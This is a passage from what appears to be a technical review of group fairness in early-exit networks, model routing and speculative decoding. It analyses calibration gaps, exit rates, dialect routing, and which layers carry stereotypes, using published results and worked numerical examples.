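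Mofakhami and colleagues replaced the confidence score with an estimate of accuracy. Their method finds held-out examples on which the same exit had similar confidence, and stops if the exit answered enough of them correctly. This corrects overconfidence on average, but it combines examples from all groups, so it can hide a difference between them.

#### Calibrated overall but not within groups

Calibration within a group is a stricter requirement. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) defines it as the model's probabilities matching actual outcomes among that group's members, not only in the whole population.

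In the invented example, a margin of size 1 means that the exit gives its answer a probability of 88%. According to the odds formula, such answers are right 95% of the time in group A and 73% of the time in group B, which has harder inputs. If the groups are equally large, the combined figure is 83%. A method that pools the groups to estimate accuracy would use 83% for everyone, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. If the required accuracy were 80%, both groups would stop at this exit, although group B's answers would not meet the requirement.

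When a model chooses between two answers, raising or lowering everyone's confidence without changing the order from least to most confident has the same effect as moving the exit threshold. This can change the gap in exit rates, but it can't give the two groups the same accuracy at the same confidence.

Calibrating each group separately would fix that problem but widen the exit-rate gap. For true accuracy at the threshold to be at least 88%, the network would have to stop group A at a margin of 0.67 and group B at a margin of 2. The exit rates would then be 81% and 7%, so the gap would grow from 32 to 74 points. Group B's overall accuracy would rise from 90.2% to 94.7%, while group A's would barely change. Kaplan found the same trade-off on a smaller scale when he required the same level of agreement for English and Chinese text. Making early exits equally reliable across groups may therefore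 require the network to use more computation for one group than for another.

Calibration also differs between groups in real data about people. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), average confidence exceeded accuracy by amounts that varied with race and education, from 1.7 points for Asian and other respondents with some college education to 11.6 points for Hispanic respondents with a college degree. In *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025), a system for detecting voice disorders was overconfident within demographic groups even after calibration on the whole population. Neither model had early exits, but if models like these used a single confidence threshold for exiting, the accuracy it corresponds to would differ between groups.

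*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test of what happens when groups share a threshold. It compared 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. No model at either hospital differed significantly between racial groups in how well it ranked patients with a condition above those without it. However, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median differences of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition.

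A model can thus separate sick from healthy patients about equally well in every group and still give one group higher scores overall. That study used the threshold to choose the answer, not to decide when to stop, but in an early-exit network, higher scores would make an exit more confident about positive answers and less confident about negative ones, so exit rates could also differ between groups.

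#### Calibrated exits can still waste computation

Even an exit calibrated for every group may stop computation at the wrong time. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski et al., 2026) points out that calibration measures whether the current answer is likely to be right, while the decision to continue depends on whether a later answer would be better. At the extreme, if every exit gave the true probability of each answer for each input, all the exits would give the same predictions and the later layers would be useless.

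Their main example is a futile input, one that no exit classifies correctly. A calibrated network has low confidence in its answer at every exit, so the input passes through all the layers and is still misclassified. They therefore trained a small additional model to predict whether to stop. Stopping is the right choice if the current answer is correct or if no later exit would be correct.

On CIFAR-100, with a quarter of the full computation, this raised accuracy from 71.9% with calibrated exits to 73.3%, although the average calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.15. In another test, a calibrated network achieved a better balance of accuracy and computation after it was deliberately made overconfident. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a network stops at the right time.

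Kubaty and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, but their argument implies that if one group has more futile inputs, calibrated exits make its members wait longer without giving them better answers. A rule that detects futile inputs removes the wait, but the answers are still wrong. The group's inputs would then exit early, and anyone who treated an early exit as a sign of an easy input would wrongly conclude that the network works well for that group.

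### Guarantees that hold only on average

Some methods choose exit thresholds with a mathematical guarantee. *Fast yet Safe* (2024), for example, uses calibration data to find a threshold that keeps the expected loss from early exit below a chosen limit. Such a guarantee applies to the average loss over all inputs, so it can hold even when losses in a small group are large.

Suppose that group B, whose inputs are misleading, makes up 5% of users in the invented example. At a threshold of 1, early exit lowers group B's accuracy from 95% to 29.3% and raises group A's from 95% to 97.9%. Average accuracy falls only to 94.4%, so the system would still meet a guarantee of losing no more than one point on average.

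*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that decides which hospital alarms to silence. The system met its guaranteed limit of 5% overall, but its error rate was 7.5% (16 of 213) for alarms without a usable pulse signal, compared with 2.9% (180 of 6,133) for alarms with all their signals. The same events appear more than once in these counts, so the ratio of 2.6 is approximate. The subgroup is defined by missing sensor data rather than by a protected attribute.

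Stronger guarantees are possible. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (2024) limits the accuracy loss among inputs that have exited by each point in time, so good results on late exits can't offset bad ones on early exits. It doesn't separate groups of people, and a useful guarantee for every individual input would need unrealistic assumptions. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) includes a guarantee that still holds when the proportions of the groups change, as long as the scores within each group keep the same distribution. To hold for every possible mix of groups, a guarantee has to hold for each group separately, because the new population could consist of one group alone.

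## What has been measured where computation varies by input?

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that reports how often a network uses each exit for people of different races, sexes or ages. In *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers* (2021), Sun, Zhou and colleagues wrote that "more work is needed" on how early exit affects social bias, such as gender bias, but their experiments covered only accuracy and speed. Chiu and colleagues' later work on faces and *Toward Fairness Through Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2023), on skin disease, mainly examine whether multi-exit networks give fair answers.

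Kaplan's exit rates for English and Chinese text come closest to showing whether exit decisions follow protected attributes, but they cover one small model and sixty topics. The other evidence comes from groups of images or from systems that vary computation in some other way.

### Exit rates for images with different backgrounds

*OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) reports exit rates for a multi-exit network that classifies objects, such as buses and birds, pasted onto photographs of places. In the training images, each kind of object usually appeared on its own kind of background, which made the background a spurious feature. At each exit, a learned gate estimated whether the exit's answer was right and stopped the computation if that seemed likely.

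The table compares three sets of test images. The "with early exit" column combines the published exit rates and accuracies.

| Background | Left at first exit | Right among those | Right overall, with early exit | Right if all images reach the last exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual for the object | 54.6% | 94.7% | 84.5% | 85.3% |
| Seen in training, but not linked to the object | 39.4% | 27.5% | 41.5% | 39.4% |
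| New | 13.1% | 58.9% | 54.7% | 55.4% |

The network stopped early three times as often on images with unlinked backgrounds as on images with new ones, although it was less accurate on the unlinked ones. The first exit would have been right for 40.1% of all images with unlinked backgrounds, but it was right for only 27.5% of those it stopped. It was therefore more likely to stop when it was wrong, as with the invented group with misleading inputs in the previous section.

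On images with new backgrounds, the gate had the opposite problem. It let most of them continue past the first exit, although that exit would have been right for 51.7% of them, not far below the 55.4% at the last exit. Shrestha and colleagues suspect this happened because the gates had never been trained on unfamiliar backgrounds. For the same reason, a network might use later exits for people who rarely appear in its training data.

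Despite these large differences in exit rates, early exit changed accuracy by only one or two points in each set. It slightly improved accuracy on unlinked backgrounds, because those backgrounds also caused errors in the deeper layers. An exit-rate gap and an error gap can therefore appear together without early exit causing the error gap. The figures come from a single training run, and the network used learned gates instead of a confidence threshold, so other multi-exit networks may behave differently.

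### What the deeper layers are worth to different speakers

The harm from an early exit also depends on how much the skipped layers would have helped. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, measured this for speech recognition by removing the top layers of a 32-layer audio encoder, each time retraining the part that connects it to a language model. With all the layers, the system got 27.2% of words wrong for Black speakers and 13.7% for Asian speakers. Without the top eight, the error rates were 51.0% and 26.5%. Both rates nearly doubled, but the increase was 23.8 points for Black speakers and 12.8 for Asian speakers. Everyone's speech went through the same number of layers, so the study has no exit rates, but it suggests that two groups could stop early equally often and still lose different amounts of accuracy.

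### Routing questions to smaller or larger models

A company with several language models can save money by using a small one for easy questions. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A router chooses a model based on the question, usually before any model has answered. A cascade tries a small model first and moves to a larger one if the answer seems poor. Cascades are more like early exit, but the most relevant audit is of a router.

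*Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (Koul, 2026) tested routers that each use one measure of a text's complexity. For each measure, Koul divided a set of standard English texts into thirds. The router then sent each new text to a small, medium or large model according to which third its score fell in.

The main test used 37,704 sentences by people learning English, each paired with a corrected version. A second test used factual questions that a program had rewritten in African American English and Indian English. Koul kept the 279 questions whose meaning a language model rated as unchanged. The table shows how often the two versions of a sentence or question went to different models.

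| Text | Measure | To a weaker model | To a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' sentences | Length | 1,272 | 474 |
| Learners' sentences | Readability | 1,147 | 2,194 |
| African American English | Length | 68 | 42 |
| Indian English | Length | 101 | 34 |
| Indian English | Readability | 11 | 51 |

When length determined the routing, about 95% of the learners' sentences went to the same model as their corrected versions, and the net shift toward weaker models was about 2%. The shift was larger for the dialect questions, probably because they were short and similar in length, so one missing word could move a question into a lower third.

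Koul attributes the shift to missing function words. "When did X air" becomes "when X air" in African American English, and learners often omit articles and prepositions. However, a smaller set of 988 sentences by native writers showed a similar pattern, with 20 going to a weaker model than their corrected versions and seven going to a stronger one. Part of the effect may therefore come from correction, which can add words to anyone's writing.

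The direction reversed with the Flesch–Kincaid readability score, which rises with the length of sentences and words. Learners' errors and missing punctuation made their writing seem more complex, so it went to stronger models more often. Two other measures, grammatical depth and a second readability score, also reversed the result for learners but showed no significant effect for the dialect questions. The choice of measure can therefore determine which group gets the stronger model more often.

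#### Separating the router's effect from the models' own bias

Koul had all three models answer every version of the 279 questions, because a weaker model matters to the user only if its answers are worse.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 31.9% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
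| Claude Opus | 60.2% | 52.3% | 48.4% |

Claude was significantly less accurate on both dialects, and the larger Llama model was significantly less accurate on Indian English. The router did not cause these gaps, because each row shows one model answering every version of the questions. The program that rewrote the questions may have caused part of the gaps by producing phrasings that real speakers would not use.

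To isolate the router's effect, Koul compared the result for each dialect question with the result that the model chosen for the standard version would have given on the same dialect question. For African American English, accuracy was 43.0% with the dialect's own routing and 42.3% with the standard version's routing. For Indian English, it was 34.1% and 34.8%, respectively. Neither difference was significant.

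This null result is weaker than it looks. Koul says it covers the questions that moved to a weaker model, but the percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of all 279 questions (95 and 97 for Indian English), not out of the 101 that moved down. If so, the questions that moved up would have offset some of the harm. For Indian English, a net 67 questions moved down. If these were typical questions and each moved by one model, the table implies a loss of 5 to 15 correct answers. The actual loss was two, which fits Koul's suggestion that a better model doesn't help with most of the questions that moved. But a test of this size could easily miss a loss of five. Koul recommends repeating the test with questions that vary more in length.

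#### How far this applies to exits

Koul's router uses only surface features of the text, so its results apply most directly to exit rules that do the same, such as HashEE, which can assign exits by how often words occur. If unfamiliar phrasing lowers a model's confidence, a confidence-based rule would give dialect speakers more computation, whereas the length-based router gave them less. Koul's way of separating the two effects would work for either kind of rule. Researchers would run every input to every exit, compare groups at each fixed exit, and only then add the exit rule.

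Unequal rates can also be deliberate and useful. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) trained models on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, to either predict or defer to another decision-maker. When that decision-maker was biased, the models learned to defer at different rates for the two groups. Models that could only decline to answer, without accounting for who would decide next, did not adapt this way. A confidence threshold resembles these models because it does not depend on how well the later layers work for a particular group.

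Any such difference can also be a privacy risk. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that patterns of deferral in a loan system could reveal demographic information. Response times in an early-exit network might also reveal it.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them in a single pass. If the small model gives a drafted token probability q and the large one gives it p, the system keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). If it rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the small one did.

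Suppose the small model continues a sentence with "he" 80% of the time and "she" 20% of the time, while the large model is evenly split. The system keeps every drafted "she" and 62.5% of the drafted "he"s, and replaces the rest with "she". The output is then evenly split, as it would be if the large model had written the text alone, and the small model's bias only slows the system down.

The acceptance rate, α, is the share of drafted tokens that the system keeps, which is 70% here. If the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, and each takes a fraction c of the large model's time, the text appears faster by a factor of

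(1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(γc + 1))

*The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (Sandler, Üstün and colleagues, 2025) found that the speedup from speculative decoding varies by language. With two sizes of GPT-2, the acceptance rate was 62.5% for English and 54.5% for Japanese. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time and takes a tenth as long to run as the large one, those rates would make English 1.72 times as fast and Japanese 1.49 times. With two Qwen models on school mathematics problems, average acceptance rates differed by 13% between the fastest and slowest languages. Japanese had the lowest acceptance rate and the lowest accuracy.

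#### Why some languages gain less

Sandler and colleagues attribute the gap to the small model's poor fit to some languages. Let r_q be the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the small model's probabilities and those of real text in a language, and let r_p be the same distance for the large model. They prove that the acceptance rate lies within r_p of 1 − r_q. For example, if r_p is 0.1 and r_q is 0.4, the system keeps between 50% and 70% of drafted tokens.

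When the large model does well in a language, the small model's fit therefore largely determines the speed. When both models do badly, r_p is large and the range is too wide to explain much. Across individual mathematics problems, the small model's fit correlated moderately (0.44) with the acceptance rate. Languages the small model rarely produced when writing without a prompt also tended to gain less speed.

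Their remedy trains the small model further and leaves the large one unchanged, so that the output keeps the same quality. The training weights each language by how much worse the two models match in it than in the best-matched language, which gets a weight of zero. Over five pairs of models, this reduced their measure of unfairness by 12% on average, and the variance in acceptance rates by 20%. The test covered only English, Spanish, Russian, Mandarin and German, so it doesn't show whether the remedy works for languages with little training data.

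#### Languages with little training data

Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, tested nine such languages, including Quechua, Yoruba and Amharic, along with Hindi, Spanish, German and Chinese. The models translated sentences from English and wrote short stories. Acceptance rates were generally higher for languages with more text available online, and this pattern was clearer for translation than for stories. The researchers note that other differences between the languages, such as how they build words, may also affect the rates.

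With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 0.8-billion-parameter drafter, text generation was barely faster in most of the nine languages. A pair of Llama models had higher acceptance rates but often ran no faster than the large model alone, or even slower, because the drafter was a third of the large model's size. Under the formula, if a drafter takes half as long as the large model and drafts two tokens at a time, the system must keep 62% of the drafted tokens to match the large model's speed.

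Paudel and colleagues also distilled the large model into the drafter. Training on translations raised the acceptance rate for translation in every language but lowered it for stories in many. Training on general text had mixed results. They had more success with a very simple drafter that predicts each token from the one before it. It made many more mistakes, but it took so little compute that it was often at least as fast as a distilled drafter.

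Acceptance rates can also understate differences in waiting time between languages, because some languages need more tokens. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) gave models the same questions in 43 languages, and Claude's answers in Thai took twice as many tokens as its answers in English at the same effort setting. Per-token measures of early exit can understate these differences for the same reason.

#### Agreement without a check

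The acceptance rate measures how closely the drafter's predictions match those of the larger model, so these studies suggest that an early exit's predictions would also match the last layer's less closely in languages with little training data. The comparison is only approximate, because a drafter is a separate model, while an exit shares its layers with the full network.

In speculative decoding, the large model catches every mismatch, so speakers of a poorly served language lose only time. An early exit returns its answer without this check, so it can also make their answers less accurate. Acceptance rates can't show whether it would.

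Language can also affect which parts of a network run. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its components, called experts, for each token. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that, in one such model, languages with little training data relied more on experts that other languages did not use, and still performed worse. This result concerns which components run rather than how many layers run.

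### When language or dialect can stand in for a protected attribute

Many discrimination laws name race and national origin but not dialect. A difference in exit rates between dialects produces a difference between racial groups only if the groups use the dialects at different rates. Suppose that the exit rate depends only on dialect, and that messages in one dialect exit early 20 percentage points less often than messages in standard English. If 60% of one group's messages and 5% of another's are in that dialect, the gap between the groups is 0.55 × 20, or 11 points. If members of the first group switch to standard English when they write to a chatbot, so that only 15% of their messages are in the dialect, the gap falls to 2 points.

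Koul's second test is the most relevant to a protected attribute because African American English is closely associated with race in the United States. But a program generated its questions, so they don't show how often Black users write this way to an AI system. Indian English may indicate national origin among users in Britain, but most English-speaking users in India write it. Differences between whole languages also depend on who the users are. A gap between Japanese and English is little evidence about minorities in Japan, but such a gap could closely follow national origin in a service that handles requests from immigrants in several languages.

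Dialect also doesn't reflect differences unrelated to wording. Two people can type identical sentences and get identical exits, but a network may still handle their faces or voices differently. To measure those differences, researchers need records of the attribute itself. Fair-Speech, the speech dataset that Kolluri and colleagues used, has 26,417 recordings labeled with the speaker's ethnicity, gender, age, first language and socioeconomic status. Running a multi-exit speech recognizer on it would produce the exit rates by group that are missing from the literature.

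## Are predictions from shallow layers fairer than those from deep layers?

Chiu and colleagues argued in 2023, using photographs of faces, that early exit can make a network fairer as well as faster because shallow layers treat groups more equally than deep ones. Later that year they extended the argument to skin disease in *Toward Fairness Through Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*. Their shallow exits had smaller gaps between groups, but much of the difference seems to come from weak classifiers and extra fairness training. Other researchers have found groups for which shallow layers perform much worse.

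### Gaps that grow with depth

Chiu and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers, froze their weights, and attached small classifiers to the features from each of the four blocks of layers. On CelebA, the classifiers predicted attributes such as attractiveness and bags under the eyes, and the groups were men and women or younger and older people. On UTK Face, a set of over 20,000 photographs, they predicted which of three age ranges a person was in, and the groups were four ethnicities.

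On CelebA, accuracy rose by 6% from the first block to the last in the 18-layer ResNet-18, while the unfairness score (a version of equalized odds) grew more than sixfold. In the 50-layer ResNet-50, accuracy rose by about 16% and the score grew more than eightfold. The pattern was weaker on UTK Face, where accuracy rose by 47% and the score grew 1.7-fold with ResNet-18. With ResNet-50, accuracy rose by about 52% and the score grew 2.3-fold.

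The skin-disease paper provides less direct evidence. It measured how well the features at each depth separate men from women, or lighter from darker skin. In both networks tested, deeper features separated these groups slightly more clearly. But they also separated the diseases more clearly, so this doesn't show that the deeper layers rely on sex or skin tone to make a diagnosis.

### Training every exit to be fair

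Both papers propose a multi-exit network with a fairness penalty at every exit. The training loss is

Σ_k α_k·(classification loss at exit k + λ·fairness penalty at exit k)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and α_k is the weight of each exit. For faces, the weights rose from 0.3 at the first exit to 0.9 at the last, because shallow exits have less capacity to learn. An image stopped at the first exit whose top probability passed 0.85.

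The researchers added exits to several existing fairness methods. One of these, MFD, uses distillation to train a student to match a teacher's internal features, with a penalty that keeps the features of different groups similar. For the multi-exit version, they first trained a multi-exit teacher with no fairness penalty, then a multi-exit student with the MFD penalty at every exit.

The table shows results with and without exits. The CelebA figures are averages over six combinations of task and group. For ISIC 2019 and Fitzpatrick-17k, which are collections of skin images, the last two columns give F1, which combines the share of diagnoses that are correct with the share of cases found. The two papers calculate unfairness differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

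| Images and groups | Method | Unfairness, no exits | Unfairness, with exits | Accuracy or F1, no exits | Accuracy or F1, with exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, sex or age | Ordinary training | 17.4 | 14.1 | 82.6% | 82.5% |
| CelebA, sex or age | MFD | 8.2 | 4.3 | 78.5% | 81.4% |
| UTK Face, ethnicity | Ordinary training | 17.8 | 16.0 | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| UTK Face, ethnicity | MFD | 15.1 | 13.7 | 79.1% | 83.1% |
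| ISIC 2019, sex | Ordinary training | 2.2 | 1.6 | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| ISIC 2019, sex | MFD | 2.4 | 1.2 | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, skin tone | Ordinary training | 18.2 | 16.0 | 51.0% | 51.6% |

The improvement is consistent. On CelebA, the score fell in all 30 comparisons, six tests for each of five methods. Neither paper reports how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

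Some of the comparisons also have problems. With MFD on ISIC 2019, the equalized odds score halved, but the share of diagnoses that were correct fell from 77.0% to 73.3% for women and stayed at 77.2% for men. Equalized odds doesn't measure this loss of reliability for women. The skin-disease paper also reports a gain for MFD on Fitzpatrick-17k, but the baseline figures match those of another method to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

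#### Results at each exit

Chiu and colleagues also measured the MFD networks at each depth on CelebA. The ordinary version has a fairness penalty only at the last layer, while the multi-exit version has one at every exit. The results are again averages over the six tests.

| Depth | Accuracy, ordinary MFD | Unfairness, ordinary MFD | Accuracy, multi-exit MFD | Unfairness, multi-exit MFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
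| First block | 76.0% | 6.0 | 77.6% | 3.6 |
| Second block | 78.2% | 12.2 | 80.5% | 4.9 |
| Third block | 81.2% | 18.9 | 81.8% | 7.2 |
| Last layer | 81.7% | 13.1 | 82.9% | 15.7 |
| Early exit | not applicable | not applicable | 81.4% | 4.3 |

With early exit, the multi-exit network was only 1.5 points less accurate than its last layer alone, and its unfairness score was much lower. Its last layer was no fairer than the ordinary network's, so the improvement in fairness came from using the shallower exits.

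In the ordinary network, however, unfairness fell from 18.9 to 13.1 between the third block and the last layer, while accuracy rose slightly. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to the penalty at the last layer. A deep layer can therefore be fairer than a shallower one if its training includes a fairness penalty. (The ordinary MFD network also has a score of 13.1 here but 8.2 in the main comparison, so the size of the improvement depends on which baseline is right.)

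### Fair exits or weak ones?

A poor classifier can have a small gap because it does badly for everyone, as in the example of random loan decisions. This may explain some of the lowest unfairness scores. About 80% of the faces in CelebA don't have the label "bags under eyes", so a classifier that always answered no would be right about 80% of the time and have a score of zero. In the ordinary MFD network, the first block was right 79.7% of the time on this task, with a score of 0.1 between men and women, so it had probably learned to answer no to almost everyone.

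Attractiveness is a better test because the labels are close to evenly split. Suppose someone keeps a share w of the last layer's answers and replaces the rest with coin flips. Its accuracy A then falls to

50 + w·(A − 50)

and its unfairness score falls to w times the original. For men and women, the ordinary network was right 81.3% of the time at the last layer and 68.9% at the first block. Coin flips would produce the same drop if w were 0.60, and would cut the unfairness score from 23.1 to 13.9. The first block's real score was 12.2, so its weakness explains most of the difference.

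The table gives the same calculation for all four cases.

| Network and groups | Score at last layer | Score expected from weakness alone | Score at first exit or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MFD, by sex | 23.1 | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary MFD, by age | 15.6 | 11.0 | 13.3 |
| Multi-exit MFD, by sex | 13.3 | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Multi-exit MFD, by age | 23.4 | 19.1 | 12.9 |

In the ordinary network, the first block was about as unfair as a randomly weakened version of the last layer. In the multi-exit network, the first exit was clearly fairer than that. This difference suggests that the fairness penalty at each exit matters more than depth.

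The UTK Face figures also fit this explanation. The full ResNet-18 put 82.4% of people in the right age range. If the 47% rise in accuracy is relative, the first block was right for about 56%, while random guessing among three ranges would be right for 33%. Replacing enough of the full network's predictions with random guesses to lower its accuracy to 56% would cut its unfairness score by 54%. The first block's score was only about 41% lower, so it was less fair than we would expect from its lower accuracy alone. If the rise was 47 percentage points instead, the first block was barely better than guessing.

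Random guessing cannot explain why the gap between groups grew sixfold on CelebA while accuracy rose by only 6%. But the tests included predicting bags under the eyes, and a classifier that nearly always answers no to that can be right about 80% of the time with almost no gap.

#### What the formula misses

Opposite gaps in true and false positive rates can cancel out in the face paper's formula, so the score can be zero even when one group gets more errors of both kinds.

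For example, suppose a shallow exit has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for group A, and rates of 65% and 35% for group B. The gaps of +15 and −15 points add up to a score of zero. A deeper exit has rates of 90% and 10% for group A, and 85% and 8% for group B. It is more accurate for both groups, and the largest gap is 5 points instead of 15, but the gaps of +5 and +2 add up to a score of 7. If Chiu and colleagues used the formula as printed, a score that grows with depth doesn't prove that the gap in errors grows too.

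#### More computation can improve fairness

In the test on ISIC 2019, both accuracy and fairness improved when the researchers raised the confidence threshold, which sends fewer images to the shallow exits. If shallow exits were fairer, this change should have made the whole system less fair. The researchers recommend a threshold of 0.999.

Early exit was still useful, since the combined system's equalized odds score was at least as low as that of any single exit. This may be because stopping only on very confident answers avoids many of the mistakes that a shallow exit would otherwise make.

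Neither paper reports exit rates by group, so we can't tell from the scores whether the system treats men and women similarly at each exit or sends them to different exits whose errors happen to balance.

### When early layers learn the shortcut

Other experiments suggest that shallow layers can be especially unfair to people or things that don't fit the usual pattern. In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 for one pass through the bird photographs described earlier, in which the background usually matches the bird. They then attached a simple classifier to each layer. The classifiers on early layers got nearly all the images with mismatched backgrounds wrong, while the one on the last layer got many more of them right. The pattern was the same on CelebA, where the task was to detect blond hair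 and most of the blond people were women.

On the bird photographs, the early layers were also more confident in these mistakes than in their mistakes on other images. A confidence-based exit rule would therefore be more likely to stop early on the images that need the later layers. This resembles the result for the invented group with misleading inputs, where the model exited early with confident wrong answers.

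The result is limited evidence about early exit. A finished network trains for much longer than one pass, and its exits may learn to avoid some of these mistakes. Only about 10 to 20% of the images that an early layer misclassified came from the groups that broke the pattern, so most of its errors had other causes. Tiwari and colleagues were also looking for useful training signals for a student, and didn't test a system that stops early.

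Their findings can be consistent with those of Chiu and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a shallow exit predicts "not blond" for every photograph. It gets every blond man wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, the lowest possible score. It also gets every blond woman wrong, so its equalized odds difference is zero, which is perfectly fair by that measure.

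#### Easy and difficult shortcuts

Whether a shallow layer relies on a shortcut may depend on how easy the shortcut is to detect. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* with images made of two pictures, one above the other. The bottom picture determined the correct label, and the top one was a spurious feature that always matched the label during training.

One study measured an image's difficulty by counting how many layers a network needed before its prediction stopped changing. The prediction at each layer came from comparing the image's features with those of known examples. Handwritten digits needed 2.2 layers on average, clothing 3.9, and photographs of airplanes and cars 6.8.

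They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify the clothing in the bottom picture and tested it with the top picture blanked out. When the top picture had been a digit during training, accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. When it had been an airplane or a car, accuracy was 99%. The network had relied on the spurious picture only when it was easier than the clothing. When the bottom picture was a Japanese character instead of clothing, the accuracies were 50% and 98%.

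By this reasoning, shallow exits should be less fair when the shortcut is easier to detect than the real evidence, and may be fairer when it is harder. A network can probably recognize a blue, watery background in its first few layers, but may need more layers to tell a person's sex or age from a photograph. This could partly explain why shallow exits did well on faces. It isn't the full explanation, because Tiwari and colleagues found the same early mistakes on CelebA, where the shortcut was a person's sex.

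*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) also warns against treating "simple", "spurious" and "early-layer" as the same thing. In some datasets, a simple feature is the best and least biased one available.

### Where a bias starts and where it shows

Studies of language models seem to disagree about which layers contain stereotypes. Distinguishing the layer where a bias starts from the layer where it appears in the output resolves some of the disagreement.

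In *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, Prakash and Lee (2024) looked for the origin of gender bias in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Given a sentence such as "The doctor said that", the models are more likely to continue with "he". The researchers ran the same sentence with a profession that has the opposite stereotype, such as "nanny", and saved some of the model's internal values at that word. They then inserted these values into the run with the original profession and checked whether the more likely pronoun changed.

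Replacing the values in layers 1 to 5 reversed the preference in 75% of cases for Llama 3, 73% for Mistral, and fewer for Llama 2. Most of the texts the altered models then wrote still mentioned the original profession, so the change affected the associated gender more than the meaning of the sentence.

However, the stereotype reached the output much later. Prakash and Lee applied the model's output layer to each layer and found that more than 70% of the sentences had the stereotyped order of pronouns only by layer 20 in Llama 3 and layer 22 in the other two models. In between, attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between words) copied the association from the profession to the end of the sentence, where the model chooses the next word. Replacing values above layer 20 at that position rarely changed the preferred pronoun.

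In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in the older model GPT-2 with a different test. They added noise to the words that name a group, which weakened the stereotype, then restored one internal value at a time to see which ones brought it back. The strongest effects came from layers 0 to 5 for gender and layers 0 to 10 for race. The word just before the stereotyped term also had a strong effect in the upper layers.

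In *Fairness Mediator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that stereotypes were easiest to detect in the middle and deeper layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The violence was carried out by a", and trained a small network on each layer to predict which social group the model would name. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the nine most predictive layers were all between 19 and 30, out of 32.

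Two differences in method reduce the apparent conflict between this finding and the tracing results. Xiao and colleagues examined only the last word of each sentence, while Prakash and Lee found the early effects at the word for the profession. Xiao and colleagues also trained their networks to predict the model's final answer, which is easier from layers close to the output.

Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, couldn't link bias to any one layer. They trained the models to identify occupations from biographies, once with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation and once with the original imbalance. The average equalized odds difference was 0.13 with balanced data and 0.42 with imbalanced data. But the internal differences between balanced and imbalanced models were only slightly larger than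 those between two models trained on the same kind of data, and they were spread across all the layers. This bias came from the final stage of training, while the tracing studies examined associations already learned from general text, so the two kinds of bias may be stored differently.

For early exit, the output matters most. An exit at layer 12 of Llama 3 that uses the model's own output layer might produce fewer stereotyped pronouns than the last layer. But the network already encodes the association by layer 12, and a trained exit could learn to use it, so stopping before layer 20 may not remove the stereotype.

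#### Accents inside speech recognizers

The evidence from speech is also divided. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, measured the distance at each layer between each recording by a second-language English speaker and the average native recording. In the Whisper models, this distance increased with the difference between English and the speaker's first language, and with the number of words the model transcribed incorrectly. Both links became stronger in deeper layers, which partly supports the claim that deep layers are less fair. In another recognizer, Canary, the link with errors was weaker.

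In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on each layer of two speech recognizers, with 17 and 18 layers, to identify which of eight accent groups a speaker belonged to. Accuracy was highest around layers 4 to 8, where it reached up to 98%, and fell to 70% by the last layer of one recognizer. Recordings of two of the groups came from other datasets, so differences in recording conditions may have made those groups easier to identify. A layer from which an accent can be identified doesn't necessarily transcribe that accent badly, so these results don't show which exit would have the smallest gap in errors between groups.

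### Exits that can't yet serve some users

A shallow layer may also be unable to produce a useful answer in a user's language. In *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B math problems in Chinese and used the model's own output layer to decode the output of each layer. Chinese tokens appeared only in the last few layers. Earlier layers tended to favor English tokens, even though the final answer was in Chinese.

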